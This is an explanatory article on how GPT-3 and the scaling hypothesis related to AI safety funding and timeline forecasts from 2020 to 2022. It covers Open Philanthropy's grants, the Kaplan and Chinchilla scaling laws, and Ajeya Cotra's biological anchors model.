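# GPT-3, the scaling hypothesis and AI safety funders' timelines, 2020–2022

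## The funders, the forecasts and the question of what came first

AI safety is technical and policy research that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. In 2020 a few charitable donors paid for much of it. Within the next two and a half years, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI published GPT-3, some prominent forecasters began to expect powerful AI sooner, and donors put more money into AI safety. GPT-3 was a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, and its results lent support to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making existing kinds of neural network much larger will produce general abilities without new fundamental ideas.

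GPT-3 may have changed funders' forecasts, and those forecasts may have changed their giving, but either link could be false. A funder who already expected rapid progress may have learned little from GPT-3, and a donor whose fortune has just tripled may give more to every cause. It is also unclear whether funders as a group revised their expectations. The best-documented revision is by one analyst, Ajeya Cotra, at one funder.

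### The funders in early 2020

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and put its giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI was one of several causes it funded. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Holden Karnofsky, then its head, reported 311 grants in 2019, worth over $200 million, for causes that included criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and global health. He expected to hold giving at about that level through 2020. He also announced that Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would be the first outside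 partner for the long-term causes, giving around $5 million a year.

The other two funders were far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with about $2 million from a Berkeley charity, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had funded for this purpose. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and has a panel assess them, and donors then decide which to fund. In its last round of 2019, described in *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), six recommenders estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, and the funders chose how much weight to give each recommender. SFF's own grants that year totalled roughly $1.8 million, and Tallinn directly gave about another $1.1 million in the last round. Some of this money went to a longevity institute, a meditation project and a group that promotes charter cities,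 so AI safety received less than the total.

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The fund paid out $875,150 in March 2019 and $415,697 in August, according to its write-ups, *April 2019* (2019) and *August 2019* (2019), and another $466,000 in November. The year's total was about $1.76 million, again not all of it for AI. Open Philanthropy regularly donated to the fund, so adding up the three funders' totals risks counting some money twice.

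The usual estimate of total AI safety funding in 2019 is $40 million, from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That was about a tenth of the estimated $416 million a year for all of effective altruism, and less than a quarter of what global health received. The estimate rests mainly on Open Philanthropy's grants database, plus a guess of $30 million a year for all other donors to long-term causes and movement-building. Its author called the numbers extremely rough.

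The $40 million is an average over 2017 to 2019, which is necessary because a single grant can dominate a year's total. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million over five years to launch a think tank in Washington, as recorded in its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. That award alone exceeds the annual estimate for the entire field. If 80,000 Hours counted it in full, it accounts for about $18 million of the $40 million. Most grants were far smaller. A month later Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, $2.65 million over two years, which was still well above the median. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field updated in January 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and its average at $1.67 million.

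The same overview cites an earlier estimate of $9 million for the field in 2017, and the philosopher Toby Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The $40 million figure is an average over three years, including 2017, so it must measure something different from the $9 million estimate. The two figures therefore do not show fourfold growth in two years.

### Timelines, medians and transformative AI

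A timeline, in this field, is a person's or group's set of probabilities for when a given level of AI will arrive. In a 2014 survey that shows the usual form, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers for the years by which the chance of human-level machine performance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% year is the respondent's median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Someone who moves a median from 2050 to 2040 still sees an even chance that the given level of AI will arrive after 2040. Surveys add a second median, the answer of the middle respondent, which is easy to confuse with the first. The middle respondent's 10% year in that survey was 2024, meaning a 10% chance of human-level performance by then, which is a much weaker claim than the 50% chance implied by a median of 2024.

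What is supposed to arrive also varies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly what people can across most intellectual tasks. Open Philanthropy preferred a different target, transformative AI (TAI), and the term was spreading by the time of *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contrasts it with concepts that direct attention to human-like or fully general systems. The standard definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three ways to qualify:

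- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms the world.
- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or most wages, in 2016.
- It could transform the world directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

AGI is defined by what a system can do, and TAI by its effect on the world. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would be TAI but not AGI if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did but was useless at most other work. TAI is in most respects easier to reach, so a forecaster will usually give it an earlier date. Comparing one person's median date for AGI with another's for TAI can therefore suggest a disagreement where there is none.

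In the same 2016 post, Karnofsky estimated a chance of at least 10% that TAI would arrive within 20 years. This estimate is the public starting point for the period. He called it moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would support a chance of at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the estimate as at least 10% by 2036 and acknowledged that the view behind it was very contentious.

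Karnofsky put little weight on surveys, since he thought most respondents answered off the cuff, or on extrapolations of computing power. He relied more on long conversations with three researchers who were also friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, though he warned that they were not a representative sample. Amodei later co-wrote both the scaling-laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. Karnofsky also said that without his estimate, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. A belief about timelines was therefore already influencing Open Philanthropy's funding four years before GPT-3.

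A 10% chance by 2036 is compatible with a median of 2050 or 2100, so the estimate alone cannot show whether Open Philanthropy's later forecasts implied shorter or longer timelines than its staff expected in 2016.

### The order of events

In August 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Washington think tank CSET a further $38.9 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists the other 2021 awards below without giving months.

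| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, data and training computation | Technical |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | Technical |
| September 2020 | Cotra posts her draft "biological anchors" report, which forecasts TAI from estimates of computation in brains and evolution; median about 2050 | Forecast |
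| 2021 | Open Philanthropy gives $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | Funding |
| 2021 | Cryptocurrency donors give about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, and $15.6 million and $4 million to MIRI | Funding |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy gives $38.9 million over three years to CSET | Funding |
| February 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launches its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund | Funding |
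| March–May 2022 | DeepMind presents Chinchilla and Gato, Google presents PaLM, OpenAI presents DALL·E 2 | Technical |
| August 2022 | Cotra publishes her revised timeline; median about 2040 | Forecast |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy; the Future Fund closes the same month | Funding |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Technical |

Taken at face value, these dates don't fit well with the simple story that shorter timelines led to the new funding. The best-known forecaster published the revised timelines a year after the large CSET grant and six months after the Future Fund's launch, when most of the new money had already appeared.

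### Four explanations

GPT-3 may have influenced funders directly. They may have read the paper or tried the model and decided that work on language models had become urgent, whatever their AI timelines. If so, grantmaking should have changed little before May 2020, and new grants should have begun within a grant cycle or two of that date and leaned towards research on large language models. Funders who never made a forecast should have responded much like those who did.

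GPT-3 may instead have affected funding by leading funders to revise their timelines. In that case, funders whose timelines did not change should have kept giving at their old level. Open Philanthropy had set up a way for forecasts to influence its giving before GPT-3 existed. In 2019 it assigned staff to "worldview investigations", which tested debatable beliefs that drove its choice of causes, and it soon narrowed the work to whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of TAI within a couple of decades. Karnofsky described this work as crucial for dividing money between causes with near-term benefits and causes concerned with civilisation's long-term future. This does not establish whether a forecast actually changed Open Philanthropy's giving.

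Those investigations also fit a third account, in which funders already expected this sort of progress. Three write-ups on the question were in late stages when Karnofsky reviewed 2019. If staff had made up their minds years earlier, spending should start rising before 2020, at a pace set by how fast the funder can hire and how many good applicants it can find, with no visible change at GPT-3. This account has a weakness, because someone who gave TAI a 10% chance by 2036 could still have been surprised by a model like GPT-3 in 2020.

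The last explanation is that donors became richer, which requires no change in their beliefs about AI. If so, giving should follow share and cryptocurrency prices, rise across all of a donor's causes together, and fall when the donor's fortune falls, regardless of progress in language models. In a small example from before this period, the Long-Term Future Fund's March 2019 round grew because a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000 after applications had closed. The managers reopened applications for two weeks to find uses for the money.

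These explanations can combine. What a donor gives to AI safety in a year equals the donor's wealth, times the fraction of it given away that year, times the share of giving that goes to AI safety. A rise in wealth increases the first term. A shorter timeline can increase the other two, since a donor who expects TAI sooner has reason to spend sooner and to favour AI over other causes. If wealth doubles and both fractions stay the same, AI safety grants double even though the donor's beliefs haven't changed. If a long-held belief had already led the donor to set a high AI share, new wealth would increase AI safety grants at once, and the increase would look like a reaction to the latest model to anyone who saw only the grant record.

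### Belief, publication and award

The explanations are hard to sort by date because a funder's decision has at least three dates: the day someone's belief changed, the day anyone published that change, and the day a grant was awarded. Usually only the last two leave a record, and many months can separate them from the first.

Cotra did most of the work on her draft between about May 2019 and July 2020. GPT-3 came out near the end of that period, and she posted the draft in September after an internal review. Her 2022 revision describes fairly gradual changes over the two years since, with no single shock behind them. She had therefore changed her mind by August 2022, and parts of the change may go back to 2021 or earlier. An engineer who worked with her colleague Tom Davidson remembers that by December 2021 Davidson had a working spreadsheet model of how quickly AI progress might accelerate.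 Davidson's report appeared about two months after ChatGPT, following a year spent mostly on new features, feedback and checks. 80,000 Hours also made the $40 million estimate for 2019 well before publishing it, in early 2020 and August 2021 respectively.

Some people may have kept quiet about their timelines on purpose. One person who attended a confidential talk in 2018 recalls that the hosts, who were close to Open Philanthropy, took short timelines seriously but worried that saying so would draw others into AI without convincing them of the danger. One person's account of an unnamed event is too little to establish what Open Philanthropy believed, but it does show why silence before 2020 is poor evidence of long timelines.

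In 2019, the median time from recommendation to payment at Open Philanthropy was 13 days. Any long delay comes earlier, while staff look for a grantee, investigate it and settle a budget, and public databases rarely date those steps. The first grant to the think tank CSET has an award date of January 2019, but Open Philanthropy counted it in its review of 2018. The August 2021 grant to CSET added to existing support, so it may reflect the think tank's growth more than any news about AI.

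Dates can rule out only a few things. A grant awarded before May 2020 was not a response to the GPT-3 paper, although someone close to OpenAI could have known the results sooner. A grant from autumn 2020 may have begun with a conversation in the spring. A forecast published in 2022 could have influenced grants in 2021 if its author was already changing her mind and talking to the grantmakers. When two events in the table are less than a year apart, people may well have made up their minds in the reverse of the published order.

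The collapse of FTX is the main exception, because a loss of wealth can reduce funding without any investigation or review. The Future Fund closed within weeks. ChatGPT appeared 19 days after the bankruptcy, so the loss of wealth reduced funding in the same month that technical news gave funders a reason to spend more.

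## What the scaling laws and GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model used to fit the scaling laws of January 2020, and the laws still held. But they describe how well a model predicts text. Forecasting powerful AI also requires knowing what models can do as their predictions improve, and the evidence on that was much more mixed.

### The scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. Researchers call the remaining error the loss and measure it in nats, a logarithmic unit. A loss of 3 nats means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, as a geometric average over the text.

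Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The shape of the network hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Scale mattered much more. As long as nothing else was in short supply, the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

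| What grows | Fitted law for the loss | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (Nc / N)^0.076 | 0.84 of the old loss |
| Training data, D | (Dc / D)^0.095 | 0.80 |
| Computation, C, spent in the best way | (Cc / C)^0.050 | 0.89 |

Nc, Dc and Cc are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens, and they cancel when one loss is divided by another. If a developer uses ten times as much computation, the loss goes from (Cc / C)^0.050 to (Cc / 10C)^0.050, which is 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, of its previous value. A loss of 3 nats would fall to about 2.67, and the average probability of the correct token would rise from 5% to about 7%. A second tenfold increase would bring the loss to 0.79 of its starting value, and halving it would take about a million times the original computation.

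These are steeply diminishing returns, but the result was important because it was regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude without visibly bending. A laboratory could therefore train small models cheaply, fit the curve, and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

The laws also implied how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is the computation used for training, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times larger, roughly double the data, and stop training well before the loss levels off.

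"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that the laws had to fail somewhere, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. The formulas also contradicted each other if extended far enough, because the law for computation eventually predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing training data could support. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. It also had no solid theory of why the laws held, and so no principled way to tell when to trust them.

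### Lower loss and new abilities

A falling loss shows that a model has found more of the patterns in its training text, but not which ones. The next small improvement might come from better spelling, more facts or learning to add. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether continued improvement in loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in ability. They compared the curve to total economic growth, which is steady but doesn't show which technologies produced it.

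Forecasters could use the scaling laws to predict the loss a given amount of computation would achieve, but not what loss would be low enough for transformative AI. This is the laws' main gap for forecasting AI timelines. Cotra used them in estimating how much computation training would take, but had to base the threshold for transformative AI on something else.

Cotra, Open Philanthropy's main forecaster, is among the people thanked in the January paper for discussions and feedback on drafts. So is Chris Olah, one of the three researchers whose views Karnofsky had relied on in 2016. Cotra therefore very likely knew about the scaling laws before they were public, when she was about eight months into work on her own report, so GPT-3 was not her first sign that larger language models would keep improving.

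### GPT-3's design and results

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, usually called GPT-3, had 175 billion. The architecture was close to that of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the largest model needed roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their formulas to conflict.

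The novelty was in how Brown and colleagues used the model. The standard method at the time was fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. They instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and wrote solved examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. They called this few-shot learning and compared it with giving one example or none.

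The loss stayed almost exactly on the earlier trend through two more orders of magnitude of computation. The few-shot scores were far less uniform. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-digit addition, judging whether one statement follows from another (ANLI, first round, where guessing scores about 33%), and recovering a word spelled backwards.

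| Parameters | Trivia | Two-digit addition | ANLI | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 32.5 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 33.5 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 33.1 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 33.3 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 | 36.8 | 0.4 |

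Accuracy on trivia questions improved steadily with size, as if each larger model could store more facts, and the largest model beat the best fine-tuned system in the comparison. Accuracy on addition hardly changed across the six smallest models, then rose from 12% to 100% over the next two sizes. No one could have predicted that jump from the smaller models' results. On ANLI, the seven smaller models scored around chance and the largest did slightly better. No model could reverse a word, though the test was somewhat unfair because the models receive text in chunks that average most of a word and never see separate letters.

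Memorisation doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, while GPT-3 got 80% of such problems right. Its mistakes often looked like a failure to carry the one. Memorisation may have affected some other scores, because a bug in their filter had left parts of several benchmarks in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so they re-scored the models on the questions they could confirm weren't in the training data, and most results barely changed.

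GPT-3 was still far behind specialised systems on many tests. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it scored 71.8 against 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model. On one of the eight, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

GPT-3's loss confirmed what the scaling laws had predicted, so the few-shot results were what was new to someone who already knew those laws. A model trained only to predict text could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for, and larger models did them better. Brown and colleagues could not say whether the model learned these tasks from the prompt or recognised them from its training. They expected text prediction alone to reach a limit, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and images.

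### The argument from scale

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest early case for taking GPT-3 as a sign of things to come in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which he has since revised.

1. The curves have not bent. Branwen had expected returns to fall off by about 100 billion parameters, and at 175 billion they had not.
2. Predicting varied text well enough requires general abilities. A small network can get by on memorised fragments. With enough data, memorising every sum takes more room than a procedure for adding, so training eventually favours the procedure.
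3. These abilities come from scale and not from clever design. Nobody built few-shot learning into GPT-3, whose architecture dated from 2018.
4. Much more scale is affordable. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million and thought that $10 million to $100 million would pay for trillions of parameters, before any improvement in method.

If all four premises are true, the scaling hypothesis is probably true too, and larger networks of the same kind might one day amount to AGI. The first premise was a measured result, and the fourth depended on spending that large technology companies could easily afford. The third has good support from the eight GPT-3 models, which differed mainly in size.

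The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Branwen had long thought logically sound but unconvincing, since the necessary text might exceed all the text in existence. After GPT-3, he believed it worked in practice. He is a clear example of a close observer who changed his mind because of GPT-3 itself, though even he did not derive a date for AGI from it. He asked how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge at which loss, and had no answer. He was scathing about AI researchers' forecasts, which he thought rested on no coherent model of progress.

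### "A disappointing paper"

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that the prevailing view of GPT-3 in May 2020 was that OpenAI had spent a colossal sum on moderate gains in benchmark scores. Opinion shifted over the next six months, as OpenAI gave outsiders limited access and people saw what the model wrote. Branwen is a partisan, but the timing he gives is plausible. It matters for dating any response by funders, because much of the persuasion came from using GPT-3, which few people could do in May. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report from February of that year, describes participants as struck that such abilities had come merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected larger models to keep getting better at learning from a few examples.

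The phrase "disappointing paper" came from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who later set out the doubts in full in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He granted most of the enthusiasts' case, agreeing that loss would keep falling without new ideas, that it might reach the limit set by the inherent unpredictability of text, and that a model that good would have a large fraction of human abilities. But he questioned how much more computation each noticeable gain in intelligence would take. The trend would matter a great deal if each gain took ten times the computation, but would be only a curiosity if it took 10¹⁰⁰ times. Enthusiasts believed the required increases were small because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought the evidence for that was poor.

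He had two reasons. One was that a prompt tests both whether a model can work out what the questioner wants and whether it can do it. A larger model may score higher because it is better at guessing the task, and readers will mistake this for being better at the task itself. The other was that BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller that Google had released in 2018, did about as well after fine-tuning as few-shot GPT-3 on most of the tests where the paper compared them. On SuperGLUE, it scored 69.0 to GPT-3's 71.8. So either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or the increase in size had added very little. He suspected that scaling mostly made existing abilities more reliable and easier to reach.

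The comparison with BERT is weaker than it looks, because BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 SuperGLUE examples and GPT-3 was given 32 per task. Nostalgebraist replied that even the fine-tuned models had only a few hundred examples for some tasks. That is true, but the objection still applies to the other tasks. His point about guessing the task doesn't fit the arithmetic results either. The prompt contained 50 solved additions, which made the task fairly clear, and the model with 6.7 billion parameters still got 88% of the answers wrong. Fine-tuning might have taught it to add, but that would be a new ability rather than one it already had.

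Nostalgebraist's argument about measurement was stronger. Branwen agreed that prompting could show that a model knew something but never that it didn't, and also thought the benchmarks had missed what was impressive about GPT-3. But Branwen's confidence came from reading large numbers of samples, a kind of subjective test that nostalgebraist distrusted. By November 2021 nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed his draft. He had written that no one knew how much of a model's ability prompting failed to reveal, then came across a March 2021 paper in which machine-tuned prompts brought GPT-style models level with BERT models of similar size. That result supports the first half of his dilemma, that few-shot scores understated what the models could do, but he knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

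In 2020, an informed reader could accept every number in the GPT-3 paper and still reasonably disagree with Branwen about how soon scale would produce something transformative. Settling that disagreement required larger models, which took another year or two to arrive, rather than more benchmark scores of the same kind.

### How Chinchilla corrected the balance

By early 2022 several laboratories had built models of GPT-3's size or larger. Most had followed its example, using extra computation to add parameters while keeping the data at about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake.

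At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, they trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of a budget in three ways. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of computation across many training runs. They fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

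L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little training data. The best balance minimizes the sum of these two terms for a given amount of computation, C. All three methods gave similar results, with parameters growing as C raised to a power of 0.46 to 0.50 and data as C raised to a power of 0.50 to 0.54. With ten times the computation, a developer should make both the model and the data about three times larger.

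Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because of the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made at each training step. Developers gradually reduce it over the planned length of a run. They planned the same length for every model and used the loss partway through to estimate the result of a shorter run. But a model partway through a run has not yet had its final small adjustments, so its loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. Kaplan and colleagues had also used mostly small models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the curve relating computing power to the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

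Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule. Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the confidence intervals Hoffmann and colleagues reported, but the comparison with Gopher does not depend on them.

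Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, the computation used for GPT-3 would have been enough to train a better model, with about 50 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. People who judged progress by parameter counts in 2020 were therefore using the wrong measure. The finding favours earlier timelines because each unit of computation could improve a model more than anyone had known. It also favours later ones because developers would need far more good text than the old rule implied. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger high-quality datasets to play a key role in any further scaling. Forecasters in 2020 had none of this information.

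### The models of 2022 and what came after

Chinchilla was one of several models that spring. Google's PaLM took the GPT-3 approach to 540 billion parameters. DeepMind's Flamingo answered questions about pictures after seeing a few examples, and its Gato used one network to chat, play video games and control a robot arm. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 turned written descriptions into images. In 2020 the case for scale had rested mainly on one company's text model. By mid-2022 several organisations had reproduced the result, and the same approach was also working on images and actions. Researchers had also found that existing models performed much better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which confirmed the suspicion that results from early prompts had understated the models' abilities.

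In May 2022, on the second anniversary of GPT-3, Branwen made predictions for the next two years. He later added notes grading his own predictions.

| Prediction in May 2022 | His later verdict |
|---|---|
| Better prompting and further training will keep getting more out of models | Right, and still true in 2025 |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Right |
| Neural networks will displace older methods on tables of data | Largely right |
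| The largest image models will resist inputs designed to fool them | Unproven; researchers mostly dropped the question |
| A larger successor to Gato may or may not generalise remarkably | Unknown; Google moved DeepMind on to a rival to ChatGPT |
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong |

He called the last of these his most important error. ChatGPT, a somewhat improved model with a more convenient interface, became so popular that rival companies dropped their caution. His technical predictions were more accurate than his prediction about companies. A timeline depends on both, because commercial demand pays for the next round of scaling.

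Scaling has continued into 2026, though developers now often train smaller models on more text than Chinchilla's ratio implies, because smaller models are cheaper to run. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, one of the additions Brown and colleagues had proposed.

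## The biological anchors forecast and its author's move from 2050 to 2040

Forecasters could use scaling laws to estimate how much computation a lower loss would require, but not the loss at which AI would transform the world. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy looked to biology for that threshold, taking the human brain as evidence that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of comparable power, and when a developer could afford it. Her median forecast was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and published her reasons, so outsiders can examine each part of the change.

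The project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Cotra released it as a draft, asked readers not to share its charts on social media, and said that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### What the model forecasts

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research, Cotra defined TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy now doubles about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half. To make this concrete enough to estimate the cost, she imagined a single trained model that would have that effect when many copies of it were running. A virtual worker that could do anything a person can do remotely would certainly qualify, and something a little less capable might.

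The forecast is for the year when the computation to train such a model becomes affordable. TAI could come sooner if several specialised models together had the same effect, or later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments.

### How much computation it would take

Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's study of the brain's computing power. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each of which fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten floating-point operations (FLOP), and processes inside the neurons add little, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. The estimate could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude. Its critics usually argue that neurons do a lot of computation that the synapse count misses.

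Cotra then adjusted for how human designs compare with nature's. Eyes have more megapixels than cameras and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but take far more resources to make. She guessed that neural networks in 2020 were a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's designs, and that the model could save about one order of magnitude by being less capable than a person. She therefore estimated that it would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second, which for text is three or four words.

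Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. A model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would therefore have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

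Training costs follow from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs. Cotra set α at about 0.8, based largely on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

H is the horizon length, the time a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets this feedback after every token, so its horizon is about a second. A model that learns from laboratory experiments might get it only after months. A horizon ten times as long requires ten times the computation, because each example takes ten times as long.

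Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. The case for short horizons is that long tasks often break into short ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave the example of a model that learns to write the next good sentence of an essay. It could write a whole essay by repeating that step, without needing a million attempts at complete essays. The case for long horizons is that some important abilities may not break up this way. Evolution selected human brains based on how their owners fared over many years, and an ability such as mastering a new skill quickly may need feedback over a similar timescale.

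Cotra split the brain-sized network into three versions by horizon and added three other ways to derive a requirement from biology. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised the sizes and weights in 2022:

| Anchor | Basis | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
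| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

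The lifetime and evolution anchors, at the two extremes, show how loosely biology constrains the answer. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, only three times what GPT-3 used. Taken literally, this would mean AI on the scale of 2020's largest systems already had a good chance of being transformative. Cotra therefore raised the lifetime estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP and still gave it little weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any one time, averaging the computing power of a nematode worm. The full distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Its middle falls within the medium-horizon anchor, which requires a hundred billion times the computation GPT-3 used.

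### From a requirement to a date

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
- The computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years from a 2020 level of 10¹⁷ FLOP, and level off after a millionfold improvement.
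- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

The medium-horizon anchor puts the training run at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which would have cost $300,000 trillion at 2020 prices. If algorithms and hardware each improve twofold every 2.5 years, both will be about a thousand times better by 2045. The run would then take 3 × 10³¹ FLOP and, at 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, cost $300 billion. That is 1% of a $30 trillion economy, so a developer could afford the run in about 2045, provided that budgets had reached their ceiling by then and algorithms were still improving.

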